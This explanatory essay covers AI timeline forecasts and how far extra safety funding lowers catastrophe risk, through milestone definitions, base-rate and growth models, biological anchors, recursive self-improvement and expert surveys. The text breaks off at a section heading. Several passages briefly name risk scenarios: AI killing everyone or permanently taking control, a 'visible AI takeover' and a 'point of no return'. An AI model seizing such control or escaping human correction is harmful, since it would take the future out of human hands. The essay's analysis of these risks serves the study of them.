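# When advanced AI might arrive, and whether more money for AI safety lowers the risk

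## What is being estimated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on society. Researchers, professional forecasters, philanthropists and governments make these forecasts because many of them expect machines that match or surpass human experts to change the world more than any earlier technology did. Some also think these machines could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. AI safety is the effort to prevent this through research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and security and rules for those systems. Funders of this work also have to estimate how much a little more spending would lower the chance of catastrophe.

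The estimates of when advanced AI might arrive and of whether more safety funding lowers the risk depend on each other. A research programme that needs eight years to produce results does little good if advanced AI arrives in two. Both estimates are also easy to misread, because forecasters use the same word for different events and the date in a headline can be any of several points on a probability distribution.

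### From Good and Vinge to the present

The statistician I. J. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also thought it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

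The word "singularity" is slightly older. According to a colleague's later paraphrase, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology accelerating towards some essential singularity in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used the idea in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted both von Neumann and Good, and thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, whether it came from computers, networks, people closely joined to machines, or biology. After that, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

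Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also describes how the prediction could fail, with hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain it. Vinge argued that competition between nations and firms makes prevention hopeless, but that people still set the initial conditions and might be able to make the outcome less bad, which is roughly the argument for funding safety work today.

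Forecasters still talk about an intelligence explosion, or about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But they seldom try to date "the singularity" itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that recursive self-improvement does not start at an exact moment, though it is useful to speak of a point by which it has clearly begun. Forecasters instead choose milestones that have a test for whether they have been reached.

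### The milestones

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under a longer definition, AI would qualify if it could entirely replace human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Surveillance or weapons technology built on AI would count too if it drove a change of that size. Neither definition requires a humanlike mind or even broad ability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people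 who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so HLMI could arrive before any workplace uses it. Other surveys use similar terms for lower thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines "human-level" machine intelligence as the point when machines collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older definition, which Karnofsky quotes, required only that AI carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

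Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means human-level ability across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses four conditions. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says these are too strict, because they include general robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities, and also too lax, because an AI could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, says more broadly that terms in this field often lack clear distinctions and that people use them interchangeably.

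The most detailed milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record. The milestones follow Good's argument stage by stage. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system makes experiments faster to run, but it need not be good at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste.

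A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the top human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, not only AI research. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom usually defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) quantifies "greatly" by requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

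Some writers don't distinguish between these three machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz applies the word "superintelligence" even to a SAR. Readers of a forecast such as "superintelligence in 2027" therefore need to check which of the three the writer means.

The definition of "advanced AI" can change a forecaster's date by years. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their medians for TED-AI that January as December 2030 and January 2035. Lifland's date is about three years later under the second definition, even though Lifland's beliefs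 about the technology are the same. All four forecasts are long out of date.

Survey answers can differ by much more. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The way people respond to a question's wording probably explains part of this gap, so it is a less clean example than Lifland's.

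Some of the dates that matter most for risk mark AI's effects rather than its abilities. Mowshowitz lists several, including the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, the time until a visible AI takeover, and the time until the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Safety work has to take effect before that last point, which could come earlier or later than any of the milestones above.

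### Reading a timeline

A complete timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, usually with something left over for "never". Suppose a forecaster spreads belief about some milestone like this, with the last half stretched thinly over many decades:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
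| 2030 | 9% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival as likely as not, is the end of 2031. There is no contradiction here. Probability piles up in a few near years and then thins out into a long tail, and the tail holds half the total without any one year in it holding much. A forecaster who names 2028 as the most likely year still gives a 78% chance that the milestone will lie in the future when 2028 ends. (The mean is of little use: distant years drag it far out, and any chance of "never" leaves it undefined.)

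Real forecasts have this shape, often to a greater degree. In December 2025 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Forty percentage points of probability fall in the five years before the median, and the next forty are spread over more than fifty years. In a discussion of the model, the AI Futures Project explained this partly by projecting that growth in computing power and the number of researchers will slow over time. If an Automated Coder doesn't arrive during the years of fast growth, it may therefore arrive much later.

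Confusing the mode with the median has led to inaccurate news reports. The title year of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was the group's mode, and they added a note afterwards that their medians were somewhat later. When they published new medians at the turn of 2026, several newspapers compared them with the old mode. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so counting from 2027 overstated the shift by about a year.

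The 25th percentile, which falls early in 2029 in the table, deserves more attention than it gets, because someone deciding when a safety technique has to be ready cares about the early part of the distribution. 80,000 Hours compares groups of experts by their 25% dates for AGI. For the researchers in the Grace survey, that date is around 2032, fifteen years before their median.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues asked their HLMI respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The SAR forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though in the same post they urge AI companies and governments to bring one about. Readers who think a slowdown is possible need to adjust such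 a forecast to get an unconditional probability. For example, suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date at full speed and a 10% chance under a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%.

### Average, marginal and counterfactual effects

The average and marginal effects of money are easy to confuse, as medians and modes are. Suppose that a field has spent $200 million and thereby cut the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. That is 200 basis points (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), so the average effect is one basis point per million dollars. A donor with another million needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much one more million would reduce the risk, given everything that others already spend. If the best projects are already funded, the marginal effect might be a fifth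 of a basis point. It could also exceed the average, for instance if the field has many trained researchers and too few computers for them.

The counterfactual impact of a donation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for a project that a foundation would otherwise have funded, the donation's effect is whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. The foundation may use that money for something better or worse than the project, or not use it at all.

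### How the two estimates join

The simplest way to combine the two halves is a product. Write *A* for the arrival of a defined milestone by a given date, *C* for an existential catastrophe, and *s* for the share of the risk that an extra dollar removes. Then

$$\text{risk removed per dollar} = P(A) \times P(C \mid A) \times s.$$

In an example with invented numbers, advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is 10%, so the risk is 5%. If an extra $100 million removes a thousandth of that risk, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, or half a basis point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so this reduction equals 50 microdooms, at a cost of $2 million each.

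The milestone has to be the same throughout. A probability that a SAR arrives by 2028 does not combine with a probability of catastrophe given HLMI. The date matters as well, since machines that arrive next year may be more dangerous than the same machines in 2045, and money spent today has less time to help. A better version therefore sums over years, with *p* the chance of arrival in year *t*, and *c* and *s* allowed to differ from year to year:

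$$\text{risk removed per dollar} = \sum_t p_t \, c_t \, s_t.$$

This still leaves out safety spending that could change *p* itself, such as funding for work on regulation or on agreements to slow development. If that work succeeds, its benefit is the difference between two whole sums, one using the arrival dates with the slowdown and one using the dates without it. Any sum that stops at a fixed date also overstates the benefit of delay, because it counts a catastrophe postponed past the cut-off as one prevented.

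Some parts of the product are better supported by evidence than others, and the probability of arrival now has some measurements behind it. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should give anyone confidence about timelines. Ten years later Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts, and the biggest reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on how fast the AI company Anthropic is making progress. But the AI Futures Project says that only some of the numbers in its model have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't bear on the step from a SAR to TED-AI, which could stall for lack of data from other fields.

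There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe given arrival, because the milestone has not been reached. Researchers can study how present systems misbehave, but they need argument to get from those findings to a percentage for much stronger ones. The share of risk that a dollar removes is even harder to estimate. Researchers can count dollars, staff and papers, but they can't observe a change in the probability of an event that happens at most once, or what would have happened if the dollar had not been spent.

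The terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If reasonable people differ by a factor of two about arrival, ten about catastrophe and a hundred about the share of risk removed, their estimates of a dollar's value can differ by a factor of two thousand. Settling the arrival date completely would only reduce that to a thousand.

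## Estimates from base rates, growth history and brain comparisons

Before anyone had good measurements of AI progress, forecasters based their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive on very general facts, such as how long people had been trying to build it and how much computation a brain performs. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote three of the most careful of these estimates in 2020 and 2021. Newer evidence has made their dates outdated, but the methods still show what someone could reasonably believe before looking at any current system. In one of the three, most of the error comes from a single number.

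### Counting years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After *N* successes in a row, the probability of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. It also applies to a run of failures.

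AI research conventionally begins with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 71/72 chance that the next year fails too, then 72/73 for the year after that, and so on. Over ten years nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{71}{81}\approx 0.88.$$

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

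The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied in 1956. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that someone using it then would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. (The choice of unit hardly matters by 2026: 840 failed months give 12.5% for the next decade.) Because the rule's initial probabilities are too high, its estimates are still too high after 70 years of failure.

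Davidson kept Laplace's structure and made its hidden assumptions adjustable. The forecaster chooses a date to start counting from, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures drag the estimate down. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there is one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

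$$\frac{1}{N+n}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. Davidson preferred values of *N* between 100 and 1,000, based on how often comparable efforts succeed, such as attempts by a serious scientific field to build an ambitious but feasible technology. With *N* = 300, the 64 failures up to 2020 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation from 2026 gives a chance of 1 − 369/379, or under 3%, for the next ten years.

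So the estimate depends mostly on the initial guess about difficulty and only a little on the record of failure. Seventy failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% on this kind of evidence must have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

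The estimates rise if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used to train the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. These were Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, for low, central and high first-trial probabilities:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
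|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson took a weighted average of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). AGI here meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

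One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, called the framework useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson replied that the trials are a convenience. The same mathematics describes a spread of belief over the total effort AGI will need, and models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence gave results within a factor of two of the framework's after a few decades. This answers the complaint about trials, but the choice of *N* is still a matter of judgement, as Davidson acknowledged.

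A more serious limitation is that the estimate deliberately ignores evidence such as the existence of language models. Davidson imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI existed yet. The 8% is therefore a starting point, and strong evidence can change it a lot. For example, observations that are twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would raise the 8% to about 63%.

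### Extrapolating economic growth

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also ignored the details of AI and looked at the size of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. If *y* is world output, the core of the model is

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=s\,y^{1+B},$$

so the growth rate is *s* times *y* to the power *B*. When *B* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Doubling times that keep shrinking by the same factor add up to a finite total, so infinitely many of them fit into a little over three times the length of the first. Output reaches infinity on a particular date.

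Roodman added random shocks to the equation, partly hoping to make this outcome avoidable, but they made almost no difference. With 2019 output as the starting point, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never would was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a small example to show how growth can accelerate. Doubling an economy's workers, factories and skills doubles its output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, because everyone can use a new idea at once. There is then four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input, including technology, triples and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it.

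Infinite output is physically impossible, and an earlier forecast gives reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. By the time that day passed, population growth had fallen by half from its 1968 peak.

Roodman's curve also fits worst in recent decades, which matter most for forecasting. If output becomes infinite 28 years after 2019, the simple equation implies growth of 6% or 7% a year in 2019, but the economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been consistently slower than the model predicted from earlier history, and that growth in the nineteenth century had been faster than predicted. The oldest data are also rough. The estimate of output in 10,000 BCE is a guessed population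 of four million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 per person.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson offered an explanation for why growth has not kept accelerating. New ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger population to look for them. For most of history, more output meant more people and so more ideas, but richer societies now have fewer children. If machines can do research, an economy could again turn output into more researchers, and much faster than by raising children. Roodman's work makes explosive growth harder to dismiss as contrary to economics, but his date of 2047 is not a forecast of when such machines will exist. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the explosion ended in a collapse.

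### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train and when someone could afford that much. Cotra measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

Cotra's calculation starts with her central estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. A network using that much computation, built like existing ones, would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

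Next comes training. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, and an example can be short or long. The computation required is

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha},$$

where *F* is the FLOP per second of the network's experience, *H* is the "horizon length" (how many seconds of experience make up one useful example), and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples a network with *P* parameters needs. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once. Running a company might give it after years. Cotra considered everything from a second to several years plausible for *H* and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. It moved the median requirement from about 10<sup>31</sup> to about 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

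Cotra combined these estimates with others based on the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the human genome and all the nervous system activity in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford the required computation, given falling hardware prices, rising spending and better algorithms, which reduce the FLOP needed for the same performance. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and a median in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

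Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices held up well, but her projection for algorithms was too low. She projected that they would improve by about 30% a year, while the research group Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't test their improvements on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

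An error like this compounds. The largest model of 2020 took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Suppose transformative AI needed a trillion times as much. If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's figures implied, closing the gap takes about 22 years. At the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data, it takes under 12. John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

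The corrected model's agreement with other forecasts made in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence that the anchors were sound and only one input was wrong, because nobody has yet trained a transformative AI and checked how much computation it took. Critics also had a point that the model was overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors themselves and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by 2026, though he was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

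Anthropic has since released figures that provide another way to test the method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that this total includes the later training stages. Since the disclosure covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more.

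Cotra's lowest median for a brain-sized network, 10<sup>31</sup>, is 100,000 times higher, but it assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2020, which is still roughly 140 times too low. Either transformative AI is still some distance away, or the anchor was too high, or algorithms have improved more than threefold a year. Kaplan's data give some support to the third explanation. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had improved the later ones. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came from image classifiers and had no separate term for gains from reinforcement learning.

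Compute is still a major input to AI research. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### The intelligence explosion and its critics

McCandlish's expectation is a modest form of Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* in reply to the stronger form. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he described that form as the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. "Accelerating" usually means growth like that in Roodman's equation, which reaches infinity in finite time.

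Thorstad's main objections concern the growth in machine intelligence itself. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before. Research also needs several inputs, so the slowest of them can hold back the rest. Thorstad doesn't rely on the common complaint that "intelligence" is too vague to measure. As the philosopher David Chalmers argued, one can use scores on a large set of reasoning tests instead, and a machine that quickly and greatly outperformed humans on all of them would be no less alarming.

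A little algebra shows how much each objection has to establish. Let *E* be all the research effort so far, and suppose that every doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings in the research ability of AI. If AI does all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to that ability:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}\propto E^{r}.$$

This is Roodman's equation again, with *r* in place of 1 + *B*. Growth explodes if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if *r* is below 1. But each doubling of ability takes more effort than the last for any value of *r*, even well above 1. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough to rule out an explosion. Thorstad needs them to be getting harder to find quickly enough to keep *r* below 1.

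Bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion harder to achieve. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Ten times the labour then speeds up discovery only about threefold. If computing power stays fixed, *r* has to exceed 2 for an explosion, and if no amount of thought can replace an experiment, the pace has a limit, however capable the AI. Growth in computing power makes an explosion easier. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, states his view of one bottleneck in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

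Some evidence about the feedback loop now exists, but it doesn't settle the value of *r*. Cotra cites METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, with AI probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. So bottlenecks haven't prevented a large speed-up. But one doubling of the pace doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating, and Cotra notes that AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the new pace, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

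Thorstad complains that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have retreated to a "weak" version, in which AI reaches roughly human level without accelerating growth or a leap far beyond us. He considers this a different claim that needs its own defence. The weaker claim may still be enough for a funder, because AI that matched top experts and then improved slowly could be dangerous. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that some reasons to worry about AI don't depend on an intelligence explosion. His concern is what else the money could fund. He says effective altruists have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from causes that can save a life for about $5,000.

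## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

AI researchers are divided about the intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues presented the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked researchers how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance after thirty years.

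These questions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts had not yet published the 2024 results when it released its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025.

### How the Expert Survey produces a date

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research. About 15% took part, for a total of 2,778 respondents. The two earlier waves covered only two of those venues, and 738 people answered in 2022. Researchers from the four new venues and the original two had similar opinions, so adding venues probably doesn't explain changes between the waves.

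Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. For questions about dates, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

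Three points are not a full timeline, so Grace and colleagues drew a curve through them. They used the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *k* and *θ*. If a respondent gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> for a date *t*<sub>i</sub> years away, and *F* is the curve's chance of arrival by then, the best curve is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i;k,\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

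They then averaged all the respondents' curves, year by year. The published "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the number of years each respondent gave would not work, because a few wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for the time until HLMI has a 50% chance was 1,310 years, and the median was 20.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match a respondent's three answers exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows an example in which a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This is a small problem, because using curves that match all three answers exactly barely changes the overall result.

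Averaging also hides disagreement among respondents. If half of them are sure that a milestone will arrive by 2040 and the rest are sure that it won't arrive before 2200, the average gives a 50% chance that it arrives by any given year between those dates, though no respondent believes this. The actual answers about automating every occupation look a bit like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one.

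### Tasks, occupations and the 69-year gap

The three waves for which Grace and colleagues give results produced these 50% dates:

| Wave | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. Respondents in both also estimated when AI would manage the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code, and the 50% date for these came forward by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also considered in 2016, 15 had later dates than in 2016. Respondents in 2023 seem to have changed their general impression of the field much more than their expectations about specific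 tasks.

The gap between the two columns is harder to explain away, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues put the questions to random groups of respondents, which means that a difference in who answered is an unlikely cause. The gap also shows up in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
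|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The table contains another framing effect. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

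Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations. Only the people answering about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would adopt the machines, although they had been instructed not to consider adoption.

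The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself. The median chance was 50% for tasks within 40 years and 10% for occupations within 50. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would have to think one at least 80% likely to get from the first figure to the second. It seems more natural to suppose that respondents gave lower odds when they thought about actual jobs, because a machine that replaces a surgeon is much harder to picture than one that does "every task" in the abstract.

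Grace and colleagues also used a third, indirect method to estimate a date. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the answer researchers gave when asked directly about tasks. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the calculation ignores any acceleration and because AI can't do everything until the slowest areas also reach human level.

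Most respondents probably make up a date on the spot when asked, and the wording affects their answer. This is a reason to trust changes between waves, where the wording stayed almost the same, more than the dates themselves, and to be suspicious when someone quotes 2047 alone. Adamczewski found that the figure for tasks has had far more publicity than the one for occupations, and recommends combining them. His combined estimate gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement. His caution seems reasonable, because if one wording draws out better thinking, combining them gives a worse answer than using that wording alone.

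Building AI and forecasting it are different skills, a problem that even perfect question wording would not solve. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting ability and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. They treat the predictions as one piece of evidence among several.

### The 5% answer

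AI Impacts asked four slightly different questions about catastrophe. Every respondent divided 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then saw one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One of these three covered only the next hundred years. The median answer in 2023 was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. The median has been at least 5% in every published wave.

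Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

The wording matters much less here than it does for dates, but agreement between the four questions doesn't make 5% accurate. People with little practice in using probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and AI Impacts discusses the worry that some actually believe something like 0.01%. Reducing the risk by a given proportion would be worth 500 times as much to a funder at 5% as at 0.01%. AI Impacts argues more modestly that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

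### Who answers

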